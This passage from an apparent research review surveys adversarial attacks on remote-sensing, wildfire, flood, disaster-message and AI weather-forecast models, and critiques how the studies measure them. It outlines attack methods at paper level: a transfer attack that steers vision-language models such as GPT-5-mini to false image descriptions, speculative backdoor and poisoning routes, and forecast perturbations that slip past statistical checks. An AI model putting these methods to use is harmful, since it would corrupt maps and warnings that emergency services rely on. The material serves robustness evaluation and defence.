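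Altering the image from one date also lowered the score for the other date. The score for the later date fell by 30% to 59% when the attacker altered only the earlier image, and the score for the earlier date fell by 25% to 58% in the reverse case. These models combine information from the two images before they produce the final map, so an authentic image can still receive wrong labels. If an agency secures its incoming images but not its archive, an attacker could still cause errors in the labels for new images by altering the archived ones.

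#### Hidden, invented and mislabelled changes

The study separated three kinds of failure, because an agency can't see from a low score what went wrong. A suppressed change is a real one that the model found before the attack and missed afterwards. An invented change is one that the model reports where the land stayed the same. In the third kind, the model still finds a real change but gets the classes wrong, for example by reporting new forest where there is a new road. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for the two datasets closest to farming and environmental monitoring.

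| Model | JL1, suppressed | JL1, invented | JL1, swapped | LandsatSCD, suppressed | LandsatSCD, invented | LandsatSCD, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | 5.7 | 67.4 | >99.9 | 33.2 | 3.9 | 70.3 |
| EGMSNet | 1.8 | 44.1 | >99.9 | 26.1 | 14.3 | 75.2 |
| BGSNet | 34.4 | 18.8 | 98.4 | 20.9 | 23.5 | 84.0 |
| CPGNet | 33.0 | 18.1 | 98.1 | 34.8 | 10.1 | 89.6 |
| ChangeMamba | 40.5 | 20.1 | 98.5 | 18.4 | 17.9 | 90.7 |
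| FoBa | 44.3 | 20.4 | 96.7 | 16.2 | 20.1 | 90.1 |

The rates can't be added together because each has a different denominator. The suppression rate is a share of the real changes that the model found before the attack, the invention rate is a share of all pixels where nothing changed, and the swap rate is a share of the real changes that the model still found under attack.

The invention and swap rates also include mistakes the model would have made without an attack, because the study did not subtract them. The unattacked HRSCD4 classified about 85% of JL1 pixels correctly, so its ordinary errors probably explain only part of the 67% of unchanged land it marked as changed under attack. The suppression rate doesn't have this problem because it covers only changes the model had found before the attack.

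Suppressing detected change matters most to someone hiding an illegal clearing, but here it was only a side effect of an attack that aimed for any error anywhere in the final map. To hide one clearing, an attacker would have to suppress the change there and keep the surrounding map believable. These experiments can't show whether a dedicated attack would do this better than the table suggests or whether the extra constraint would make it harder.

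#### Compared with random noise

In the change-detection study, calculated changes to the images did far more damage than random ones, so an attacker could do much more harm than the models' ordinary fragility would cause. Random noise lowered the models' average scores by at most 0.05%, and shifting the images by up to one pixel lowered them by 1% to 3%. An attack using a single gradient step lowered them by 47% to 60%, and one using ten steps lowered them by 85% to 90%.

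However, the comparison favours the attacks, because the typical noise was only about a quarter as large as the attack's changes. The noise had a standard deviation of half a brightness level, and the experimenters cut it off at two levels. A single gradient step moves almost every value by two levels. A fairer test would randomly raise or lower each value by two levels. The theory of aligned changes predicts that such noise would still do far less damage than the attack, but the study did not test this.

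#### When the attacker has the wrong model

Perturbations made for one change-detection model lowered that model's score by 88.1% on average, but lowered other models' scores by an average of only 4.4%. The largest average effect on another model was 26.6%, when perturbations made for CPGNet were applied to BGSNet. Both use the same encoder to extract features from images. On one of the city datasets, the effect between these two models reached 53.3%.

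Differences in setup may explain why this result seems to contradict the transfer-learning study, where perturbations worked across models. That study allowed changes eight times as large, tested a simpler task, and used perturbations designed to work on models the attacker had not seen. The change-detection study tried only direct transfer of an ordinary attack, and it warns against treating the low average as security. Keeping a model secret probably helps against small perturbations, but less if the model uses a public encoder.

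### Models that describe images in words

Vision-language models let users ask questions about an aerial image instead of reading a map. In July 2026, *GeoThreat* showed that an attacker can steer such a model towards a false description of the attacker's choice without access to the model itself.

The attacker picks a target image of the desired scene, such as a car park, and alters an image of something else, such as a housing area. The alteration makes the two look similar to five public CLIP encoders, which researchers trained to match pictures with text. The method minimises

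ℒ = [1 − cos(whole images)] + λ[1 − cos(local details)]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. The first term compares summaries of the whole images, and the second compares selected patches of the altered image with matching parts of the target. λ sets the weight of the second term. Using both terms worked better than using either alone. Against GPT-5-mini, the success rate in one test rose from 42.2% with whole images only to 50.0% with both.

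The budget was again 16/255. In the main test, each victim described each of 500 altered images in one sentence, and a language model rated from 0 to 1 how similar each description was to the same victim's description of the target image. A score above 0.5 counted as success. The source images came from UCM and the targets from another land-use dataset, SIRI-WHU, or the other way round.

| Model | Type | Success, UCM to SIRI-WHU | Success, SIRI-WHU to UCM |
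|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | general, open | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | general, open | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | general, open | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | general, commercial | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| GeoChat | remote sensing | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TEOChat | remote sensing | 70.8% | 72.6% |

The success rate was zero with unaltered images. This study also lacked a random-noise test, but that matters less than in the transfer-learning study. Random noise may well cause errors, but it has no particular tendency to make the model describe a car park that the attacker chose beforehand.

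The two models built for remote sensing were not clearly safer than the general ones, and they were more vulnerable when classifying images. GPT-5-mini resisted best in the description test, but one improvement in the attack weakened its resistance considerably. The best earlier method had fooled it in only 29.6% and 39.4% of cases. Some of the other models may share components with the attacker's encoders, since vision-language models typically include a pretrained encoder such as CLIP.

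The scoring is rather generous. In the harder direction, the average similarity for GPT-5-mini was 0.50, so many "successes" may have matched the target only loosely. The images were also small, at 224 by 224 pixels, and showed clearly different types of land. The experiment did not test the finer task of changing a model's answer about whether a particular street is flooded. Still, users have less to check in a false sentence than in a false map, because a sentence has no outline to compare with the image.

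### Poisoned data and backdoors

These are all evasion attacks, and there is much less evidence on poisoning. The multispectral segmentation study mentioned earlier poisoned its training data, but the change-detection study excludes poisoning and backdoors from its tests. Mei and colleagues list backdoor experiments on traffic signs, lane markings and faces, which show that backdoors work on images but don't measure the risk for a land-cover map.

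In a land-cover model, the trigger might be a small pattern that an attacker adds to training images labelled "forest". If the attacker later gets the same pattern into an image of cleared land, the model labels the land as forest.

An attacker who poisons a model without using a trigger needs access only to the training data. If a developer takes labels from an older land-cover map, someone who changed that map could teach the new model the same errors. Checking a sample of labels against field visits would catch crude changes to the labels, but not a "clean-label" attack, in which the attacker alters the training images and leaves the labels correct. Mei and colleagues include one such attack in their survey, though it did not involve satellite images.

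An attack could also come through a public pretrained model. A backdoor planted in the frozen layers could plausibly survive retraining of the last layer, as the weakness in the transfer-learning study did. This is an inference, because that study attacked clean models. Testing it would mean planting a backdoor in a public model, adapting the model to land-cover mapping and checking whether the trigger still worked.

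### How much of this applies to crops

None of these experiments tested attacks on maps of the crop in each field, yield forecasts, weed detectors or leaf-disease classifiers. The closest results concern whether land is classified as farmland.

In the change-detection study, attacking both images lowered scores for the farmland class in LandsatSCD by 36% to 84%, depending on the model. For cropland in JL1, scores fell by 17% to 96%. The JL1 figures are hard to interpret because the models scored only about 30 out of 100 on cropland without an attack, so even the model that lost 17% may not have learned to recognise cropland well.

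#### Crop types and yields

Wheat and barley, unlike farmland and desert, can look almost the same on a given day, so crop maps often use many images from one growing season. This could make attacks harder, because an attacker might be able to alter only one or two of the images. But the small differences between crops may also make the model less certain and so easier to mislead. An experimenter could test which effect is stronger by altering one image from a season, then several, and counting how many fields change label.

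For yield forecasts, an attack could count as successful if it causes an error large enough to trigger an insurance payment, and the experimenter would report how often attacks succeed. The average error over a whole region would be a poor measure, because an attacker may want to change the forecast for one insured district and keep the rest accurate.

#### Weeds and leaf diseases

Weed detectors and disease classifiers mostly use close-up photographs rather than satellite images, so the general research on photographs is more relevant to them. The seed pictures that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked resemble these photographs more than any satellite dataset does. An ordinary leaf classifier is unlikely to resist a white-box attack, but it is less clear who would attack it. A farmer who photographs a sick plant has no reason to fool the app. The motive is stronger if someone else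 uses the answer, for example to decide on compensation or to certify a shipment as healthy.

If a leaf classifier's accuracy hardly changes as ε grows, staying at about 95% for example, the model might be exceptionally robust, but the test might also be faulty. The test program might have given the model the clean images instead of the attacked ones, the gradient might be almost zero, so that the attack never changes the image, or ε might be on the wrong scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the experimenter sets ε to 0.03 by mistake, the attack changes practically nothing.

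Testing with a large perturbation budget ε can expose such errors. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, so with four equally common leaf diseases it can be right at most 25% of the time. An accuracy of 95% at that budget would prove that the test was faulty. High accuracy at a smaller budget would not prove this, but accuracy under a competent attack should fall at some point as ε rises to 0.5.

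In a sound test, the experimenter would first measure the model's accuracy on clean images, then save the altered images and confirm that the model received them. They would then raise ε until the attack succeeds, and repeat each step with random noise of the same size. All photographs of the same plant should also go in either the training set or the test set, not both. Otherwise the model may recognise the plant or its background, which would inflate its accuracy on clean images.

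#### Greenhouses

In an automated greenhouse, a computer reads sensors for temperature, humidity and soil moisture, and often acts on the result directly by controlling vents, heating and irrigation. As with the forged fire data described earlier, an attacker who can replace those readings doesn't need an adversarial example. If a false reading shows dry soil, the controller will water the plants. Reasoning like this is enough to identify which inputs need protection, but an experiment would be needed to measure how long a false reading would go unnoticed and how much of the crop it would damage.

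## Computer experiments on flood maps and wildfire detectors

Researchers seem to have attacked emergency models far less often than land-use models. The two most detailed experiments were on water maps and smoke detectors. The first corrupted training labels, and the second added noise and pictures of clouds to photographs. Neither used gradients to find the most damaging change, so they are better evidence of how the models perform on bad data than of how they would perform against a skilled attacker.

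### Teaching a model the wrong riverbanks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models for Inland Water Body Segmentation*, Kothari, Murali and colleagues (2025) studied models that mark water in Sentinel-1 radar images, a step in flood mapping. They corrupted the training labels but not the radar images. This is a poisoning experiment, so it doesn't show how a trained flood model would respond to deliberately altered images. No published study seems to have tested that.

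The experiment used 1,263 radar images of the Amazon basin, each 512 by 512 pixels. Each image had a mask that labeled every pixel as water or land. The team computed the masks from Sentinel-2 optical images, using an index that distinguishes the two. They then trained U-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on 883 of the radar images and tested it on 253.

To imitate annotators, who make most of their mistakes at boundaries, the team eroded a third of the training and validation masks, dilated another third and left the rest unchanged. Erosion narrows a river by removing water pixels along its edge, and dilation widens it by adding them. A program repeated the operation on each altered mask until another round would have exceeded a cap on the number of wrong pixels, up to a maximum of 100 rounds.

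| Cap on wrong pixels per mask | Accuracy | IoU | Dice | Land labelled as land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no corruption | 95.5% | 0.823 | 0.770 | 97.1% |
| 12% | 95.5% | 0.822 | 0.769 | 97.5% |
| 17% | 95.2% | 0.814 | 0.758 | 97.9% |
| 20% | 94.6% | 0.790 | 0.725 | 98.1% |
| 25% | 92.0% | 0.708 | 0.597 | 98.4% |
| 30% | 82.8% | 0.496 | 0.253 | 99.6% |

U-Net performed well up to a cap of about 17% and then deteriorated quickly. Kothari, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) report in the peer-reviewed version, published under the same title, that most of the other models declined gradually.

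The caps overstate the corruption in many masks. They appear to refer to all the pixels in an image, so if water covers 10% of the image, erosion can delete all of it without reaching the 12% cap. In one example, the mask had no water left at the 25% level. As the corruption increased, the model's overall accuracy fell even though it labelled land correctly more often, so the additional errors must have been missed water. This may be because masks with deleted water train the model to label rivers as land.

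Accuracy also makes the damage look smaller than it was. IoU is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area that either covers. Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For a single class, the two are related by

Dice = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU)

Dice can therefore never be lower than IoU, yet it is lower in every row of the table. The IoU figures probably average land and water, while the Dice figures cover only water. If so, the model's performance on water fell by about two thirds at the highest level, from 0.770 to 0.253, while its accuracy fell by only 13 percentage points.

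A deliberate attacker could probably do more damage with fewer changes. Kothari and colleagues made some rivers wider and others narrower, so the errors may partly have cancelled out at low levels of corruption. Someone who wanted to hide floods would only make rivers narrower, perhaps in just one type of landscape. However, the experiment corrupted two thirds of the masks, and a spot check would reveal the erased rivers.

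Corrupting many masks would be easier where a program produces them, because anyone who could alter the optical images, or the threshold that the program applies to them, could change many masks at once. Some of the Sentinel-2 images in this dataset were incomplete, so the program produced incomplete masks, mostly in clusters. These faults were accidental, and in the example that Kothari and colleagues show, the trained model still found the water missing from the mask.

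### Why the water's edge matters most

In a flood, the important pixels are the ones that are normally dry. If a river 400 metres wide spreads 40 metres over each bank, a map that shows only the normal channel misses the entire flood but still covers 400 of the 480 metres of water, which gives an IoU of 0.83 for the water. If the scene is 5 kilometres wide, the same map is 98.4% accurate.

The flooded strips in this example are only two pixels wide at the 20-metre resolution of the Global Flood Monitoring service, but they may contain the houses and roads that rescuers need to know about. Shokati and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep learning for rapid flood mapping* that data of this kind can also guide insurance claims. Moving the flood's edge by two pixels could wrongly mark a row of houses as flooded or dry.

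Nearly all the pixels in a small river lie along its edges. In the Amazon experiment, a single round of erosion at the smallest setting removes one pixel from each side, which erases a channel two pixels wide. Even the models trained on uncorrupted masks had trouble tracing narrow tributaries, so a village on one of these could be missing from the map without any attack.

The Amazon experiment measured how well models find water in general, so its scores can't show how much of a flood the models would miss. An experiment designed for flood work would score only the newly flooded pixels, or measure how many metres the predicted flood edge is from the real one.

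### Noise and clouds in front of smoke detectors

Cameras on high ground can spot a wildfire from its first small plume of smoke. In *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Wildfire Prediction Models* (December 2024, revised April 2025), Ide and Yang tested detectors that look for such plumes and draw a box around each one.

The tests require only the detector's output, so they work on any type of model. Ide and Yang pasted small clouds into the images, since earlier studies had found that clouds were the most common cause of false alarms. They decided against gradient attacks, which depend on each model's internals; single-pixel attacks, which are very inefficient on an image of 640 by 640 pixels; and abstract patches, which would not appear in a surveillance camera's view.

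That is a sensible way to test everyday reliability, but it understates the threat from an attacker who has broken into the camera feed and can insert any pattern. A patch that looks absurd to a person would reveal the attack only if someone looked at the image. If staff look only after an alarm, a patch that prevents the alarm could go unseen.

The study compared one convolutional network, YOLOv8n, with one transformer, RT-DETR-l. A convolutional network builds up its analysis from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while a transformer can directly relate distant parts of the image. Both models were trained on 2,704 images and tested on 1,661 photographs, all of which showed smoke.

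#### Noise over the whole image

The first test changed each photograph x into

x′ = (1 − a)x + aσr

Here r is random noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, σ is the standard deviation of the photograph's values, and a is the noise level. At a = 0 the photograph is unchanged. As a increases, the noise gets stronger and the original image gets dimmer.

Ide and Yang measured the effect with mAP, a score that depends on how much smoke the detector finds, how many false detections it makes and how closely its boxes fit. The models differed most at a = 0.21, where YOLOv8n lost 51% of its score and RT-DETR-l lost 87%. According to Ide and Yang, a person would barely see the noise at that level and would notice only that the image was darker.

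The detectors seem much more sensitive to random noise than the change-detection models described earlier, but the noise was much stronger. In a photograph whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels out of 256, a = 0.21 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 10 levels, compared with half a level in the change-detection study. The smoke test also combined noise with dimming, so it can't show which of the two made detection worse.

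The models tended to fail in different ways. In the examples that Ide and Yang show, YOLOv8n began to detect smoke only once it was clearly white, which would delay the alarm. RT-DETR-l began to mark parts of the sky as smoke, even where there were no clouds. These are a few selected photographs, and the study didn't count how often each error occurred. The mAP loss doesn't show this either. A detector that loses half its score doesn't necessarily miss half the fires, because the score also falls when boxes fit the smoke badly, which may not matter to a dispatcher.

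#### One small cloud at a time

In the second test, Ide and Yang divided each photograph into a grid of 25 by 25 cells and pasted a cloud 25 pixels wide into one cell at a time. This gave 625 versions of each photograph and more than a million trials per model. The table gives the main results of both tests, with some of the study's percentages converted into counts.

| | YOLOv8n | RT-DETR-l |
|---|---|---|
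| Smoke missed in unaltered photographs | 165 of 1,661 (10%) | 559 of 1,661 (34%) |
| Loss of mAP at noise level 0.21 | 51% | 87% |
| Loss of mAP at noise level 0.40 | 90% | 99% |
| Trials in which a cloud made the model miss smoke it had found | 9 of 935,000 | 0 of 688,750 |
| Trials in which the model drew a box around the cloud | 32 of 1,038,125 | 98 of 1,038,125 |

The cloud almost never hid smoke that a model had already found. Ide and Yang nevertheless conclude that a cloud easily overturns a correct detection, with a probability of about 50% for YOLOv8n and 34% for RT-DETR-l. By their own definitions, these percentages are for the reverse case, in which a model missed the smoke in the original photograph but reported smoke after they added the cloud.

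These new detections are hard to interpret. Because every photograph contained smoke, the scoring counted any box as correct, even one around something other than smoke. Ide and Yang describe the percentages as averages over all 1,661 photographs, but YOLOv8n missed smoke in only 165 of them, so its average could not have exceeded 10%. If the 50% refers to those 165 photographs alone, YOLOv8n reported smoke in about 51,000 trials where it had previously found none, but drew a box that closely matched the cloud in only 32 of them. Nearly all the rest must have had some cause other than YOLOv8n mistaking the cloud for smoke, possibly a difference in how the test program handled the original and altered photographs.

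In this test, the models missed smoke mainly through ordinary detection errors. YOLOv8n missed it in one in ten unaltered photographs and RT-DETR-l in one in three. The study gives no false-alarm rate because measuring one would require photographs without smoke. The closest substitute is the number of boxes the models drew around the pasted cloud, which was very small for both.

The clouds that deceived a model were usually close to the smoke. More than 80% of them were in a horizontal strip that covers a fifth of the image. Most of the smoke in the test photographs was also in this strip, just above the horizon. Ide and Yang suspect that the models had learned to focus on it. Pasting a small cloud at a random position is therefore a weak test of what an attacker could do by choosing the position carefully.

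This evidence is too weak to justify an agency's choice between convolutional networks and transformers. Ide and Yang tested one model of each type, mostly with default settings, and the transformer had ten times as many parameters. They cite other studies in which transformers resisted noise better, and suggest that their result may be due to a shortage of wildfire training images.

### Maps of damaged buildings

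After an earthquake or a storm, rescuers need to know which buildings have collapsed. A damage-assessment model typically compares satellite images from before and after the disaster and gives each building a grade, such as "no damage", "minor", "major" or "destroyed". There seems to be no published attack on such a model.

Deciding what counts as success in the experiment is difficult. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* points out that researchers define the task inconsistently. Changing a building's grade from "minor" to "major" might not affect a rescue, but changing it from "destroyed" to "no damage" could send a team to the wrong street. An average over all the grades would treat both errors as equally serious.

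Burn-scar and landslide maps often rely on comparing images from two dates, as do the change-detection models described earlier. Those models usually predicted the wrong classes under attack, so an altered archive image could plausibly cause errors in the maps too. *Demotivate adversarial defense in remote sensing* (2021) tested attacks on the segmentation of single aerial images and found that they lowered the IoU by 11% on AIRS, a dataset of roofs, and by 14% on ISPRS, another dataset.

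The same study found that a change of location reduced performance more than the attack did. An undefended model's IoU fell from 74% to 58% on untampered images from a new location. This is a serious problem for disaster work, because a disaster may well strike a place the training data don't cover.

Damage models may also rely on the wrong evidence. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) deals with models that judge a building by its surroundings. If a model grades a house as destroyed mainly because there is rubble around it, an attacker might be able to change the grade without altering the house in the image. The study does not present the shortcut as an attack, so this is a guess, but altering only the pixels outside the building would be an easy way to test it.

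### Messages from people in distress

Emergency services can also use software to sort posts and radio messages by urgency. An attacker doesn't need to break into anything to reach this software, because anyone can publish a post and anyone with a transmitter can use a maritime radio channel.

Sosea and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Multimodal Disaster Tweet Classification*, attacked models that classify disaster tweets from both their text and their pictures. Changes to the text fooled the models consistently more often than changes to the pictures. A version of ViLBERT, which processes text and pictures together, resisted the attacks best. Large language models have since become an alternative to such classifiers. Imran, Ziaullah and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, tested how well they perform across different disasters and styles of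 writing, which is different from testing them against deliberate attempts to mislead.

*SeaAlert* (2026) studied two models that rate the severity of maritime distress messages, using a test that included 15 messages written by hand to trick them. Some mentioned an emergency only to deny it, some relayed another ship's call, some were ambiguous, some announced a drill, and others described a real emergency without the usual code word. The models matched each other on denials and relayed calls, and neither classified any of the drills correctly.

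A drill message can easily mislead a model because it can contain all the words of a real distress call, plus a short statement that it is only an exercise. If a model overlooks that statement, a rescue boat may set out for nothing. Fifteen messages are far too few to estimate how often this would happen, and *SeaAlert* presents them only as a first stress test. But both models failed on every drill, which is reason enough not to let either send out boats on its own.

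### From a wrong output to a missed emergency

An attacker usually needs access to the camera or its feed to alter a smoke detector's input. With full control of the feed, they could replay an older recording without smoke, which would mislead a person as well as the model. The noise and cloud tests don't show how likely it is that an attacker could add something to the image but not replace it.

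The experiments also leave out the people who receive the alarms. An operator can check a false alarm by looking at the picture, but receives no alert when the detector misses a fire. False alarms still cause harm if there are enough of them. A network of 100 cameras that each send one image a minute produces 144,000 images a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 144 false alarms a day. An attacker who doubled that number might persuade the staff to make the detector less sensitive, and it could then miss a real fire. To test how operators react, researchers would have to give them a manipulated feed and measure how long they took to respond.

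The delay also depends on whether later images or other sources reveal the fire. A detector that misses the smoke in one image may find it a minute later, once the plume has grown. A second camera, a satellite's infrared sensor or a phone call may reveal the fire sooner. A realistic test would alter one source, leave the others intact and record how many minutes later the alarm came. Ide and Yang tested single photographs, so their scores can't be used to calculate the delay.

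Even a different sensor may not provide an independent check. If someone systematically corrupted the optical images used to make the Amazon masks, the radar model could learn from those masks to miss the same water. The radar and optical maps could then agree even though both were wrong.

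## Computer experiments on AI weather and cyclone forecasts

To attack a weather forecast, researchers choose a place, a time and a kind of weather, then search for small changes to the starting data that make the model predict that weather there and then. In three studies from 2025, such changes added false storms to AI forecasts, removed a heatwave and moved cyclones. In all three, researchers altered the finished estimate of the atmosphere that the model starts from, rather than altering a satellite reading and following it through a weather service's processing. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the models than about the services that use them.

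### From scattered readings to a forecast

An AI weather model starts from a grid that covers the globe and holds values such as temperature, wind and pressure at many heights. With points one degree apart, the grid has 65,160 points and more than 5 million values. The model has learned from decades of past weather how such a grid changes over the next few hours. It predicts the next grid, then uses that prediction to make another:

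X̂ₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ), X̂ₜ₊₂ = f(Xₜ, X̂ₜ₊₁), and so on

Here X is a grid built from observations and X̂ is a predicted grid. Google's GenCast predicts 12 hours ahead at each step, so a two-day forecast takes four steps. An error in the starting grids carries into every later step and may grow.

Weather stations, balloons and satellites don't take their readings at neat grid points. Data assimilation merges these scattered readings with a short forecast from the previous grid, called the background. For a single value, the simplest version is

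xₐ = x_b + K(y − x_b), with K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σₒ²)

The result xₐ lies between the background x_b and the observation y, closer to whichever has the smaller typical error, σ_b or σₒ. If the background is 18 °C, a thermometer reads 20 °C and both are equally reliable, the result is 19 °C. Falsifying the reading by 1 °C would move the result by 0.5 °C. If there were 99 other equally good thermometers at the same spot, the same change would move it by only about 0.01 °C. Real systems solve this problem for millions of values at once.

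The European weather centre ECMWF began running its AI Forecasting System operationally in February 2025. The system's starting grids come from the centre's conventional, physics-based system, according to *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (2025). The US agency NOAA launched a suite of global AI models late in 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026). Most AI models still need a starting grid assimilated from observations, but *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes two that learn to forecast directly from observations, Aardvark Weather and ECMWF's GraphDOP. The attack experiments used research models, not the systems ECMWF and NOAA run.

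### Inventing extreme weather

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a model that starts each prediction from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps. Repeating the process with different noise gives a set of possible forecasts.

The randomness makes an attack harder, because a change that works with one noise pattern may fail with another. Calculating a gradient through all the steps would also take too much computing power. The attack therefore uses a shortened version of the process with two noise levels, and draws new noise in each of its 50 rounds of adjustment. It searches for changes δ to two successive grids that minimise

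A(f(Xₜ + δₜ, Xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁))

In this formula, f is the whole forecast and A measures how far it is from the forecast the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to fake a storm over London could set A to minus the lowest wind speed at the grid points around the city. A smaller A then means stronger wind at all of them. For each variable, the changes must average zero and have a standard deviation no larger than a budget ε.

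#### What "0.1% of the measurements" means

Imgrund and colleagues describe the attack as altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, but this is not a count of altered readings. The attack can change every value in both grids by a very small amount. The percentage appears to measure how much these changes add to the error that the grids already contain. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the total error rises from σ_b to

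√(σ_b² + ε²)

If the typical existing error is 1 °C, typical changes of 0.07 °C raise the total error to 1.0025 °C. This 0.25% increase was the most the experiments allowed. Changes of about 0.045 °C would raise the total by 0.1%.

The 0.25% limit is meant to represent control of one polar-orbiting satellite. Imgrund and colleagues reasoned that about 100 satellites feed ECMWF's assimilation, so an average one accounts for at least 1% of the total observation error. They set the limit lower to be cautious. They did not run an assimilation system to measure what one satellite can change.

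#### The test and its results

The team randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a time in 2022 for each. They altered the grids two days before that time and took the median of five GenCast forecasts.

They defined an extreme event by its deviation from the usual value for the place and day of the year. For every grid point, they found the largest deviation in each year on record and took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima, a level exceeded in only about one year in a hundred. They then averaged this level over the globe to get one threshold each for wind, temperature and rain. These thresholds are much stricter than the most extreme 1% of days, though a worldwide threshold is easier to exceed in places where the weather varies a lot.

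| Invented event | Average increase in error needed | Average effect at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme wind | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s (111 km/h) |
| Extreme heat | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Extreme rain | less than 0.05% | +221 mm in 12 hours |

Imgrund and colleagues compare the wind figure, a 12-hour average, to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Places farther from the equator needed somewhat larger changes, but even in the most resistant places the changes stayed below the limit. GenCast is a diffusion model, and two older attacks on such models failed to reach the thresholds for wind and rain. The study reports average effects rather than the share of attacks that succeeded.

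### Hiding a storm or a heatwave

Imgrund and colleagues tried to hide three historical disasters by altering the grids two and a half days before each peak, using the full 0.25% budget. GenCast had forecast all three correctly from the unaltered data.

For Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the attack removed all the rain from the forecast for the target region. The intermediate forecast steps showed the storm dropping its rain over the ocean and weakening before it reached land, so they would have looked plausible to a forecaster who checked them.

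The attack on the European heatwave of 2006 was less convincing. It targeted only the eastern part of the heatwave, but extreme temperatures also disappeared from neighbouring areas. The altered forecast predicted 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which would look very odd in midsummer. An attacker could avoid this by aiming for a believable temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack lowered the predicted wind at the real landfall site near New Orleans and raised it at another place, and the forecast track moved there. Katrina is one of three chosen cases, so the results don't show how often an attempt to hide a disaster would work.

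### Why changes this small are hard to notice

Weather services check whether each reading is consistent with its neighbours, with earlier readings and with the best available estimate. These checks would catch a thermometer reading that is 15 °C off, but not a change of 0.07 °C in a value that is uncertain by 1 °C. The attack works by making millions of such small changes, chosen so that their combined effect on the forecast is as large as possible, as in the weighted sum described earlier.

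Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a statistical check on the total error would reveal the attack. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the normal error is constant and exactly known. The check still caught only 3.1% of the attacks that produced false forecasts of extreme wind, 3.0% of those for heat and 0.2% of those for rain. It caught more than 95% of the older attacks in all but one comparison, because those attacks needed much larger changes.

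They concluded that statistical detection is not a viable defence, but the test does not support so broad a conclusion. It measured only the size of the total error, which the attack keeps small, and not the pattern of the changes.

Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) reran the GenCast attack for comparison in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, a study of how people might one day weaken heavy rain. The attack's changes to temperature and wind were largest high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. A check that accounts for where natural errors tend to occur might therefore find changes that a check on total error misses.

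### Moving a cyclone's track

Forecasters use separate software to find cyclones in a forecast and trace their paths. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) used a method called Cyc-Attack against an AI forecast model combined with such software. Google DeepMind's GraphCast made the forecast, and TempestExtremes searched it for low-pressure centres with a warm core and linked them into tracks.

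The tracker follows fixed rules, so it has no gradient that an attacker could use. Deng and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate it, using GraphCast forecasts for 285 cyclones from 2019 to 2024. Cyclone centres take up less than 0.01% of a map, and at first the network reported false cyclones all over the globe. They reduced these errors by marking a blurred spot around each centre in the training data. The version they chose found 81% of the tracker's cyclone positions.

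The attack then works backwards from the desired track. It first changes GraphCast's forecast until the substitute tracker outputs that track. Next, it searches for changes to GraphCast's two starting grids that make the model produce a similar forecast. Finally, it adjusts those grids again to bring the resulting track closer to the desired one.

#### How far the tracks moved

In the main test, GraphCast forecast ten major storms over nine and a half days. Deng and colleagues chose target tracks that averaged 440 km from the original tracks in one set of examples and 1,147 km in another. They report that altering the starting grids produced 65% of the target tracks, compared with 4% for an older method. Some forecasts contained other storms that the attack was supposed to leave in place. If the 65% includes those storms, it overstates how often the attack moved a track.

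The score is also lenient. A track counted as a success if at least half of its positions were within 2 degrees (about 220 km) of the target. The forecasts still missed 62% of the target locations when judged position by position on the map.

For Hurricane Zeta in 2020, the team tried targets at several distances:

| Average distance of target from original track | Target locations reached | Counted as a success |
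|---|---|---|
| 755 km | 0% | no |
| 480 km | 40% | no |
| 240 km | 40% | yes |
| 180 km | 50% | yes |

The two successes are weak evidence because the target tracks were about as close to the original as the scoring's margin of error, so the unaltered track might also have passed. When the target was 480 km away, the forecast followed the start of the target track and then left it. At 755 km, the original track disappeared and no new one appeared. Zeta also disappeared from the forecast when the team tried only to remove it, so erasing a storm from a forecast seems easier than moving it.

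Deng and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. A distant target may require larger changes than the attack's limit allows, and altering only the two starting grids may give the attacker too little control over the 38 steps that follow. Altering GraphCast's finished forecast worked better, producing 75% of the desired tracks, but an attacker who can do that has already broken into the forecasting system.

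#### Signs of tampering

The attack could change each value by up to three standard deviations, and some of the altered grids were physically doubtful. The height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level, never exceeded roughly 6,030 metres in the natural data but reached about 6,460 metres in the altered data. Deng and colleagues call this a slight excess that a smaller limit on the changes could probably fix, but a smaller limit would also make the attack less able to move a storm.

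They also trained a detector on normal weather maps to flag grids that fit the usual patterns poorly. At its most sensitive setting, it caught the attack in three of ten cases. When they adjusted it for each storm using examples of the attack on the other nine, it caught eight of ten without flagging any unaltered grid. At the strictest setting, it caught none, with or without the adjustment. Ten storms are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the improvement supports the idea that checking patterns can reveal attacks that a size check misses.

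### Changing one variable or one region

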